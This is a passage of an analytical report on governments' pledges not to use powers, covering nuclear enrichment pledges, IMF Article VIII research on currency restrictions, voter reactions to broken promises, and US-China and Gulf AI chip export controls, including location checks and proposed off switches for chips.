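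However, raising the penalty from $8 billion to $80 billion would cost the promisor nothing more that year, since it would have kept its word anyway. A government that expects to keep its pledge should object to the larger penalty mainly if it fears an accidental breach, a false accusation or an unusually large future gain. The duty to consider whether a violation was deliberate, and to allow time to correct it, addresses accidental breaches. It protects less against false accusations, because the United States judges whether the UAE has committed a violation. Independent fact-finding would help here too.

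The UAE's history partly confirms that states pledge to give up powers they do not want. In March 2008, before the Americans asked for Article 7, it had announced a policy of buying its fuel abroad. But a pledge that requires little sacrifice at signing can require more later. Since 2009, the United States has accepted Iranian enrichment and then signed an agreement that may allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia. Article 7 was worth more to the United States in those years than when the UAE signed it, because by then the UAE could more easily have abandoned a mere policy.

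A state can also refuse the pledge because someone else will supply it on easier terms. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, defended the Saudi agreement by saying "We're not the only show in town", according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. This is a good argument about reactors, which Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have offered to build, but a weaker one about enrichment. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors.

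When a state will not accept a full ban, the beneficiary can offer more or ask for less. A shorter pledge with a real penalty for breaking it may be worth more than a permanent one with none. The Saudi talks may have produced a shorter pledge. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the joint study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. In that case, the arrangement would amount to a ten-year pledge. But the published text does not contain it, so other countries in the region cannot tell whether the pledge exists or what Saudi Arabia would lose by breaking it.

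Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley asked their own government for a smaller pledge, a written commitment not to transfer enrichment technology after the two-year study without a second review and vote in Congress. A later administration could still seek approval for the transfer. As of early December, the administration had not agreed.

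## Checking whether such pledges change what governments do

The UAE has not built an enrichment plant since it promised not to, but it might not have built one anyway, so this case alone cannot show whether the pledge had any effect. Researchers can better judge a pledge's effect when many states face the same choice and only some make the promise. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, has given its members such a choice since 1945, and political scientists have used its records to test whether the promise changes what governments do.

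### Articles XIV and VIII of the IMF treaty

Suppose an importer owes a foreign supplier $10,000 for machinery. His government is short of dollars and wants to keep them for food and fuel, so the central bank refuses to sell him any. The bank has restricted the current account, which covers payments for goods, services, travel and interest, but not investments such as foreign shares.

Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty forbids such restrictions unless the Fund approves them. Many founding members could not comply at once, so Article XIV lets a joining state keep and adapt its existing restrictions, with no time limit. A state that accepts Article VIII permanently gives up this permission.

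Acceptance is therefore closer to a waiver than to a non-exercise pledge. It is still a useful test, because a state volunteers to give up something the treaty allowed and may later badly want it back. The Fund can approve temporary restrictions, much like an emergency exception. It has rarely used its formal penalties, so a state that breaches its commitment is hurt mainly by traders and investors taking their business elsewhere.

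Many states restricted payments after promising not to. *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) reports that the Dominican Republic did so every year from 1967 to 1997, and Britain from 1967 to 1971. Another 38 members kept the promise throughout, though some had made it only recently. The Fund may have approved some of the restrictions, so they were not necessarily all illegal.

### The first estimate

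Simmons compared 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, using a statistical model to estimate how likely each was to restrict payments in a given year. The model controlled for economic growth, currency reserves, the balance of payments, swings in trade prices, borrowing from the Fund, and the time since the country last had restrictions.

A country still under Article XIV had an estimated 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for a country in the same circumstances that had accepted Article VIII. The difference was largest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions. After five years it was only about two points, because by then hardly any country went back to restrictions, whether or not it had accepted Article VIII.

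Simmons explained the pattern by reputation. A government that has just opened its currency market has not yet convinced traders that the market will stay open, and its officials still have the staff and rules to close it again. If the government has made a legal promise, it has more to lose by closing the market. Countries with a strong rule of law at home kept the promise more often, which fits this explanation, since they had a better reputation to protect. Countries also broke it more often when their neighbours did, perhaps because traders blamed them less. The Fund does not seem to have enforced the promise through its loans, since borrowers were more likely than other countries to have restrictions.

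### The selection problem

Another possible explanation for these results is that governments that never meant to restrict payments were more likely to accept Article VIII. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 50 governments favour open trade, and one in five of them restricts payments in a given year. The other 50 favour control, and four in five of them restrict payments. The promise doesn't change either rate, but 40 of the governments that favour open trade make it and only ten of those that favour control do. As a result, 16 of the 50 governments that made the promise restrict payments, compared with 34 of the 50 that didn't.

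| | Made the promise | Did not make it |
|---|---|---|
| Open governments that restrict | 8 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Controlling governments that restrict | 8 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| All governments that restrict | 16 of 50 (32%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Comparing open governments with other open governments, and controlling ones with other controlling ones, shows that the promise had no effect on restrictions. The 36-point difference in the totals comes from the different mix of open and controlling governments among those that made the promise and those that did not. If the promise had made each country that accepted it five points less likely to restrict, the totals would differ by 41 points, and only five of those points would be due to the promise.

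A researcher can make the fairer comparison if she can tell the two kinds of government apart. Simmons could measure growth and reserves, but she had no direct measure of how strongly a finance minister believed in open markets.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem using Simmons's data. The raw gap was larger than in the example. By von Stein's count, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26 per cent, while other countries did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 per cent.

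Much of this gap did not seem to come from the promise, because the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before acceptance. Once von Stein allowed for economic conditions, countries about to accept behaved much like countries that already had. This is partly because the Fund usually waited until a member had removed most or all of its restrictions before urging it to accept.

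Governments might instead have removed their restrictions early because they planned to make the promise and wanted a good record beforehand. Von Stein thought this less likely. Countries were more likely to restrict payments in the years after acceptance than in the year of acceptance, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation. Countries that eventually accepted had also restricted payments less than other countries long before accepting.

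### Allowing for what nobody can measure

To separate the promise from the kind of government that makes it, von Stein modelled the two decisions together. In simplified form, a country accepts Article VIII if

*a* + *u* > 0,

and it restricts payments if

*b* + *e* > 0.

Here *a* and *b* stand for circumstances that a researcher can measure, such as growth, and *u* and *e* stand for everything else, such as the minister's beliefs. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, Simmons's method works. But if countries with a high *u* tend to have a low *e*, the countries that accept would have restricted less even without the promise, and her method wrongly counts that difference as an effect of the promise.

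Von Stein estimated separate equations for countries that had accepted and countries that had not. Among those that had accepted, the correlation between the unmeasured factors was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is strong evidence of selection. For the others it was −0.34, which could be due to chance.

After this correction, the promise reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on. Von Stein concluded that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect estimated with the standard method, depending on how long a country had been free of restrictions.

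On this account, acceptance works mainly as a screen, because preparing to accept takes political effort that governments expecting to bring restrictions back will not make. A screen is still useful to an exporter deciding whether to sell on credit, who cares more about whether he will be paid than why. But it gives him information about the government that made the promise, and Von Stein warned that the promise seems to do little to restrain a state if the conditions that led it to accept later change.

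### The reply by matching

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that governments do not make these promises at random, and said that a promise made at random would not be worth much. But they argued that a promise can both attract governments that mean to keep it and hold them to it later, when keeping it becomes inconvenient. They also thought the treaty deserved some of the credit if governments removed restrictions early in order to make the promise.

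Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a marker for the years after a country had accepted. Only countries that have accepted can have this marker, so it predicts acceptance perfectly. Simmons and Hopkins pointed out that such a model has no correct estimates. They also ran it without the correction for selection. The estimated first-year effect was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 in their own run with the correction. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the difference from Simmons's original result. Most of the difference came from other choices, especially how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions.

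This reply also weakened the 2000 article by showing that its estimate depended heavily on a technical choice that a reasonable researcher could have made differently. With von Stein's way of handling time, Simmons's own model gave an effect of about 12 percentage points a year after restrictions ended. Simmons and Hopkins stressed that even their smallest estimate was a large relative change, a fall in the chance of new restrictions from 24 to 11 per cent.

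They then tried matching, which compares each country that accepted with a similar one that did not. They followed 66 countries from four years before acceptance to one year after. For comparison they had 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not accepted, but most were useless because the countries had almost no prospect of accepting. The researchers found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

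The matched countries had restricted payments equally often in the four earlier years and were close on most economic measures. Simmons and Hopkins also looked for outward signs of the political will that von Stein had treated as unmeasurable, by checking whether the matched countries were similarly open to foreign capital and equally likely to belong to the world trade system.

Acceptance reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year it happened and by 24.2 points the following year. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects consistent with the data, just includes zero for the first year and runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points for the second.

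| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw difference in the data | 50 points |
| Simmons | 18 points one year after restrictions end, 27 at the peak |
| Von Stein | 13 points in the first year, almost none later |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 18 points in the year of acceptance, 24 in the next |

Matching cannot rule out a hidden difference between two countries that look alike. A government about to accept may be more determined to open its economy than its match, even if both belong to the same trade bodies. The matched countries were also unusual. Von Stein had found that restrictions fell sharply before acceptance, but in one typical matched sample 66 per cent of the accepting countries still had them the year before. Since the Fund generally did not let a member accept while it was restricting payments, some of the improvement in the first year probably reflects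 what the country had to do before it could accept. That is an effect of the arrangement, but it is different from keeping a promise under pressure. One year after acceptance is also a short time to test whether the change lasts.

Acceptance probably restrained some governments, mostly in the first few years after they opened up. Most of the estimates are consistent with an effect of 10 to 25 points in those years. The raw difference of 50 points greatly overstates the effect, as would a simple count of the governments that kept their word.

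### When a different party takes power

A change of government is a harder test, because the new leaders did not choose to make the promise. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) argued that earlier studies had left out an important measure of what governments want, which is whether the executive had moved to the left or the right. They also used matching, with a procedure that searched for the most closely balanced groups of countries.

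They found that the promise had a smaller but still significant effect after a shift from right to left. This is better evidence of durability than the earlier studies provide, because a left-wing government that inherits the promise is less likely to share the beliefs that led its predecessor to make it. It also partly addresses von Stein's warning. A beneficiary should still expect less protection after such an election than before it.

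Party politics can also affect the initial terms of a promise. McWarda and Park (2025), in *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash?*, argue that left-wing parties in developing countries are generally reluctant to make investment treaties, which strengthens their bargaining position and affects the treaties' design and how long they last. If they are right, a promise from a reluctant government may be narrower but more likely to survive the next election, because its most likely opponents helped to write it.

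### Whether voters punish a broken promise

The IMF studies measure what governments did, but they cannot easily show why. Leaders may keep promises because voters dislike those who break them. Political scientists test this with survey experiments, in which people read different versions of an invented story and then rate the leader in it. The researcher assigns the versions at random, so people cannot choose their own group.

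Michael Tomz published the best-known of these experiments in 2007. He told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both, so the versions differed only in the broken threat. About 49 per cent of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about 33 per cent of those who read that he stayed out. More recently, Lotem Bassan-Nygate, Jonathan Renshon and two colleagues repeated the experiment in seven democracies, including Brazil, India and Japan, and found broadly the same reaction.

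The 16-point difference may not be entirely a penalty for inconsistency, since some people dislike a president for threatening war at all. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two reactions in 2016 by adding a version in which the president made the threat and carried it out. As an invented example, suppose people give the president an average score of 5 out of 7 for staying out, 4.6 for threatening and then fighting, and 4.2 for threatening and backing down. The president loses 0.4 points for choosing force and another 0.4 for not doing what he said. Tomz's comparison of staying out with backing down would count all 0.8 points as the penalty for inconsistency, which is twice its actual size. Kertzer and Brutger found both reactions. Hawkish people mainly minded the inconsistency, while dovish people mainly minded the threat.

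Breaking a non-exercise pledge is the reverse of the case Tomz studied, because the leader promises restraint and then acts. Jack Levy, Michael McKoy, Paul Poast and Geoffrey Wallace tested this in 2015 with a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. People punished him, but less than a president who promised to send troops and then stayed out. Voters may therefore do less to hold leaders to a pledge of restraint than Tomz's figures suggest.

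Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 experiment comes closer to a treaty promise. He asked Americans about a president's decision on trade barriers and told some of them that the barriers would break a trade agreement. The information mattered mainly to people who had no strong opinion about trade. Those who firmly supported or opposed protection judged the president by the policy and paid little attention to the agreement.

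Chaudoin's result casts doubt on relying on voters to enforce a pledge, since the people with strong opinions are often the ones who write to legislators, give money and vote on the issue. It also fits Simmons's finding that democracies were no better than other countries at keeping the Article VIII promise, after she accounted for the rule of law and economic conditions. If voters had been the main enforcers, democracies should have done better. Importers and foreign lenders probably did more to enforce the promise, because they lost money whenever a government broke it.

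### How far the evidence applies to security powers

Governments restrict currency payments often enough for researchers to count the cases, and the IMF publishes the records every year. Neither is true of most security powers, so even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose a pledge halves how often states use a power, from one year in 20 to one year in 40. If a researcher followed ten states with the pledge and ten without it for 20 years, she could expect five uses in the first group and ten in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. She would need roughly 900 years of observations for each group, such as 45 states followed for 20 years, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. No security pledge has produced nearly that much evidence.

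Secrecy makes the count of recorded uses unreliable as well as small. An importer who cannot buy dollars knows it at once, but a company may never find out that an intelligence agency has read its files. A pledge can also give officials a reason to hide what they do. Recorded uses of the power would then fall after the pledge even if real uses did not, and researchers relying on the public record would wrongly conclude that the pledge had worked.

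Another difficulty is that the IMF estimates are averages over good years and bad ones, so they may not show how governments behave in emergencies. Simmons noted that several countries with otherwise excellent records, including South Korea and Singapore, imposed restrictions during the financial crisis of 1996–97. Their earlier behaviour would have been a poor guide to what they did then. This fits the cost-and-gain model, in which a crisis can raise the gain from using a power. In a military crisis, that gain might rise much further.

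The means of enforcement differ too. Blocking currency payments upsets thousands of traders, who can all raise their prices or leave, but cutting off a rival's supplies may upset only the rival and a few exporters, while the government's own voters approve. The survey experiments suggest that many of those voters would judge the measure by whether they wanted it, and they cannot judge a measure that is kept secret.

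The finding about selection applies best to these pledges, because it does not depend on how often states use a power. France, for example, had stopped using its veto long before its 2015 pledge. A beneficiary can compare the state that pledged with a similar state that did not, looking at what each did when faced with the same temptation to use the power.

Official records can sometimes show that a pledge changed a decision, which statistics cannot do. If cabinet minutes show that ministers wanted to use a power, could have used it, and decided against it because of the pledge, that one episode is better evidence than 20 years in which the power went unused. However, such papers usually stay closed for decades, so a beneficiary who has to decide now whether to trust a pledge will seldom have them.

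## Pledges not to use export controls on AI chips and their inputs

Unlike most security powers, export controls are used often and usually published, so outsiders can see fairly quickly whether a government is keeping a promise of restraint. In November 2025 the United States and China each suspended an export control that hurt the other, and a year later a dispute over AI chips strained the arrangement.

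### The power to restrict exports

Article XI of the GATT forbids WTO members from banning exports or limiting their quantity, except in a few cases such as temporary food shortages. It does allow them to tax exports.

China gave up most of its power to tax exports when it joined the WTO in 2001, by promising to charge export duties only on 84 listed products. It later taxed exports of rare earths, which were not on the list, and limited how much companies could export. The United States, the EU and Japan complained, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against China in 2014, and China dropped the duties and quotas the next year. Since then it has restricted rare earth exports through licences, which the pledge on duties does not cover. China justifies the licences on security grounds.

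Under the security exception in Article XXI, a member may take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Because Article XI already forbids most export restrictions, a pledge not to restrict chip exports is largely a pledge not to rely on this exception.

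The United States has long argued that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia, holding that it could decide whether an emergency existed. Russia could define its own security interests and choose how to protect them, but it had to act in good faith, and its measures needed a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia met these conditions and won. The United States lost in 2022, when panels found that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not respond to an emergency. It again appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the rulings never took effect.

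China complained to the WTO about American chip export controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to resolve national security questions, and no panel appears to have ruled on the complaint. Trade law therefore gives chip buyers little practical protection, and they depend on what the supplier's government promises.

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list foreign persons it considers a threat and restrict exports to them. BIS does not have to consult the public first, and the act exempts it from the general statute that lets courts review agencies' decisions, so an affected company has few ways to challenge a restriction.

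### The exchange of November 2025

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. A listed company could avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2025), the Affiliates Rule took effect as soon as BIS issued it on 29 September 2025. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones. BIS adds the stakes together, so a distributor owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another also needs a licence.

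The distributor is then subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners, even if that owner has the smaller stake (Mondaq, 2026). An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how large the stake is, must find out or apply for a licence.

On 9 October 2025 China issued six announcements of new export controls. One, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (MOFCOM, 2025), required the commerce ministry's approval to export certain foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, including parts for chips and AI equipment. A factory in South Korea, for example, could have needed China's permission to ship such parts to Texas.

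Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to hold back some of these measures. China made its concessions through two separate suspensions.

| Suspended measure | Suspension began | Due to end | Related controls still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 10 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Controls on companies listed by name, and on advanced chips for any company with its headquarters in China |
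| China's six announcements of October 2025, on rare earths, lithium batteries and industrial diamonds | 7 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Licensing of medium and heavy rare earths, from April 2025 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, from December 2024 | 9 November 2025 | 27 January 2027 | Ban on dual-use exports to American military users |

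The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes larger Chinese concessions than China's own announcements do. It states that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, and that this meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But according to the law firm Pillsbury, China had not announced any change to its April 2025 licensing. A general licence is also still a permission that the ministry can stop granting. A year later the United States was still asking China to ease its curbs, and rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. A company planning its magnet supply should have relied on the ministry's text rather than the White House's description of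 it.

### A promise on television and a rule in the register

American exporters first learned of the suspension on 30 October 2025, from a Fox Business interview with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). The White House published its fact sheet two days later, but the suspension did not begin until 10 November. An exporter who relied on the interview and shipped to an affected company before then without the required licence would have broken the law.

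The same gap opened again in 2026. Bessent announced in late September that the two countries would extend their truce by two months. BIS had still not published a notice when National Law Review (2026) advised companies to assume that the Affiliates Rule might return. The notice appeared on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension. China announced its own two-month extension the same day, as part of a wider hold on tariffs and trade countermeasures. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) described this hold as effectively extending the truce.

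The rule returns automatically because BIS decided to restore the controls when it suspended them. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) has two phases. The first removes the new controls for a year, and the second restores them from 10 November 2026, "extending indefinitely".

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule "through" 10 January 2027 in its summary but "until" that date in its operative line. This small inconsistency makes it less clear whether the suspension covers the 10th. BIS used "until" in 2025 to include the last day, so the controls should return on 11 January, but an exporter shipping on the 10th would want to check with BIS.

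### What the suspension protects

The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule protects access to much less AI computing than its prominence suggests. Before November 2026, advanced AI chips already needed a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, whichever Chinese company owned it and whether or not it was on the Entity List. The suspension helped such companies to buy other goods, such as ordinary electronics and machine parts. BIS could also still add any affiliate to the Entity List by name.

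The pledge's legal form is also weak. China could argue more from the White House fact sheet than from BIS's rules, because the fact sheet publicly states that the United States "will suspend" the Affiliates Rule for one year. A tribunal might treat that statement as a binding declaration, but it would have bound the United States only for that year, which is over.

An under secretary signed the latest extension, but the two presidents made the original bargain, and Trump's support protects the suspension for now. If he changed his mind, he could end it without asking Congress, and so could a successor.

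China's rare-earth controls remain the main deterrent to ending it early, and they will deter less as the United States finds other suppliers.

The record so far covers one year and one extension. Before that, the United States issued the Affiliates Rule two weeks after trade talks with China in Madrid, during a truce on tariffs. Beijing objected to the timing, but the truce did not rule out such a measure.

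### The chip rule of November 2026

Ten days after extending the suspension, BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to computing power in another way. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

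The new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work between buildings. The rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will receive or use them.

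None of this broke the American promise of 2025, which covered the Affiliates Rule and some tariffs and port fees but not new export controls. But the new rule is worse for a Chinese AI company than the suspended Affiliates Rule, because it applies to companies that are not on any American list and have no listed owners.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing would want to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". She advised it not to bring back its rare-earth controls, which would have wrecked the truce. Within days, China extended its separate suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, moving the end date from 27 November 2026 to 27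 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

The suspensions therefore held despite a real provocation, which is better evidence of their strength than a year without one would have been. But China had other reasons to wait. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, and the rare-earth suspension would end in January anyway, so China could keep its promise for seven more weeks and still threaten not to renew it.

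### Refusing new chips, ending service and disabling old ones

A government that controls chip exports can block a buyer from getting more chips. It can also stop companies from servicing chips the buyer already has, and in principle it could have those chips disabled. A pledge has to name each of these powers, because they affect the buyer differently.

Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi holds 35,000 advanced chips. If the United States refuses to license any more, the owner can still use those chips to train models and serve customers, but it falls behind competitors who buy newer ones. The more chips the owner already has, the longer it can wait for the dispute to end or for another supplier to catch up, and the less leverage the United States gets from refusing licences.

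Export controls can still cut off service for chips that a buyer already owns. Chips fail, and data centres need replacement parts, software updates and sometimes the manufacturer's engineers. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, about 27,000 would remain after five years. Without software updates, known security flaws would stay open and newer programs would become harder to run. Chip factories have already lost this kind of support. In October 2022, after Washington restricted American support for advanced chip production in China, American toolmakers withdrew the staff who maintained the machines of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chip manufacturer.

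A working remote off switch would make owning the chips almost worthless, because the owner could lose the use of all 35,000 in a day. Buying more chips would give no protection and would only increase the possible loss.

The November 2026 rule gives the United States legal power over chips already delivered, without any switch to turn them off. If a foreign data centre begins using its chips to provide restricted access to Chinese companies, it needs a new authorisation, even if it bought the chips lawfully. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies to whoever holds the chips, including someone who took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

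That penalty depends on the operator wanting more American chips. An operator planning a larger data centre will probably comply, but one that has all the chips it needs and no American assets may not. The United States has some control over chips already exported because it can refuse to supply new ones, but this control weakens if the buyer finds another supplier. A supplier worried about this has a reason to want an off switch in its chips.

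### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the new controls

Buyers outside China have also had difficulty predicting American policy. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and limits for most other countries. It also controlled the weights of some AI models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

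The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS had in effect promised not to use it, but had also said that a replacement was coming. A Malaysian investor who started a data centre that summer was therefore safe from the rule but had no assurance about its replacement. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the rule and, in the same document, imposed the licence requirement on Malaysia.

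The investor could also have cited older BIS guidance that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant policy shift. The firm adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control remote access. Lawyers may now argue that BIS still needs one.

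BIS also reinterpreted an existing control. Since 2023 its regulations had restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In November 2026 BIS asserted that this had always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS told companies to voluntarily disclose any violations under this reading. A company that had followed the earlier guidance could therefore be accused of a violation.

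BIS can fairly reply that renting gave Chinese companies much of what the sales ban was meant to deny them. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through third countries. That is a good reason to add a control, but it gives little support to the claim that the control already existed. A beneficiary who relies on an agency's interpretation should ask the agency to promise that any change will apply only to later transactions.

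### Supply promises to the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have tried to secure their supply of AI chips through agreements with Washington. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a partnership on AI and plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with Washington that November. The Commerce Department then authorised chip exports to G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. Each may receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

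The public statements about these arrangements give quantities and conditions but contain no promise that Washington will never refuse or withdraw a licence. An authorisation for 35,000 chips lets a company receive them but does not oblige the United States to authorise the next 35,000. The export regulations also allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. BIS used this power in May 2024, when it revoked licences under which Intel and Qualcomm sold chips to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

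The November 2026 rule treats the UAE somewhat better than Malaysia. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. Exporters can use the exemption without applying for a licence, which makes it more useful than a general statement of friendship. But BIS decides who is preapproved and can amend the rule as quickly as it made it.

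The Gulf states' best protection against export controls is probably that the United States wants their money and their business. Gulf companies have promised large investments in America, and American cloud and AI companies plan to use the Abu Dhabi campus, so cutting off its chip supply would hurt American companies too. A local company that runs its own data centre for local customers would have less of this protection.

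### Location checks and off switches

Suppliers worry that smugglers will move chips from an approved country to China. One proposed safeguard is a location check, in which a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes *t* seconds to return, the chip can be at most

*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2

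kilometres from the server. A reply that returns in 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip appear farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server there.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification on advanced chips before export, but not an off switch. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that data-centre operators could use to monitor their chips, including their location. Location checks would not detect renting, because a chip in Malaysia can serve a customer in Shanghai without moving.

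Proposals for disabling chips go further. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested in 2024 that chips could need a periodically renewed digital licence to keep working at full capability. A supplier could then restrict a chip by not renewing its licence, without sending the chip a command. Like an exporter waiting for BIS to extend a suspension, the owner would face a restriction if an official failed to act.

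Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia had denied that the chip had a back door. The dispute suggests that even the possibility of an off switch can drive buyers away, much as the threat of seizure drove German deposits out of London in 1920. Beijing also had an interest in promoting Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive.

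A supplier's promise not to disable chips is easy to believe if the chips have no off switch, because the supplier has no means of breaking it. But the supplier then cannot disable stolen chips either. If the chips do have a switch, the buyer will want to know who holds the keys and whether any change to the software needs the buyer's consent. A government's pledge not to use the switch would not be enough if the manufacturer could use it on its own, or if a court could order the manufacturer to use it.

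### Malaysia's promise on rare earths

In a trade agreement signed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to ban or set quotas on exports to the United States of critical minerals or rare earths, which are used in chips and electronics. This looks more like a classic non-exercise pledge. It matters because Malaysia hosts one of the few large rare-earth processing plants outside China.

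Malaysia's promise is stronger in form than the American and Chinese suspensions, because it was made to a named beneficiary in a signed agreement and has no two-month deadline. Its scope is less certain. Within days, Malaysia's trade minister said that the country would keep its existing ban on exporting raw rare earths, which it uses to encourage processing at home. That is consistent with the agreement only if the promise covers just processed rare earths. The promise also rules out a "ban" or "quota" but not export taxes or slow licensing, which could reduce supplies just as effectively.

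The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures. Malaysia had negotiated it mainly to limit American tariffs, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency statute used to impose those tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia then had less reason to carry out its side of the agreement, although the United States could still impose tariffs under other laws.

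Malaysia's promise did not protect it from American chip controls. Thirteen months after the signing, BIS put Malaysia on its list of countries with a higher risk of diversion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls when it reviews licence applications. Malaysia can therefore improve the chances that licences are approved by policing its data centres, and its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia might have done better to ask for chips when it promised minerals, since each government would then have had something the other needed.

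### What a chip pledge could contain

Buyers want predictability because a data centre takes years to build and pay for, and its chips lose value quickly. A two-month suspension does not help them. If they expect Washington to change the rules, they will spread their orders among several suppliers or buy Chinese chips where they can, even if those chips are worse. The supplier then loses sales and some influence.

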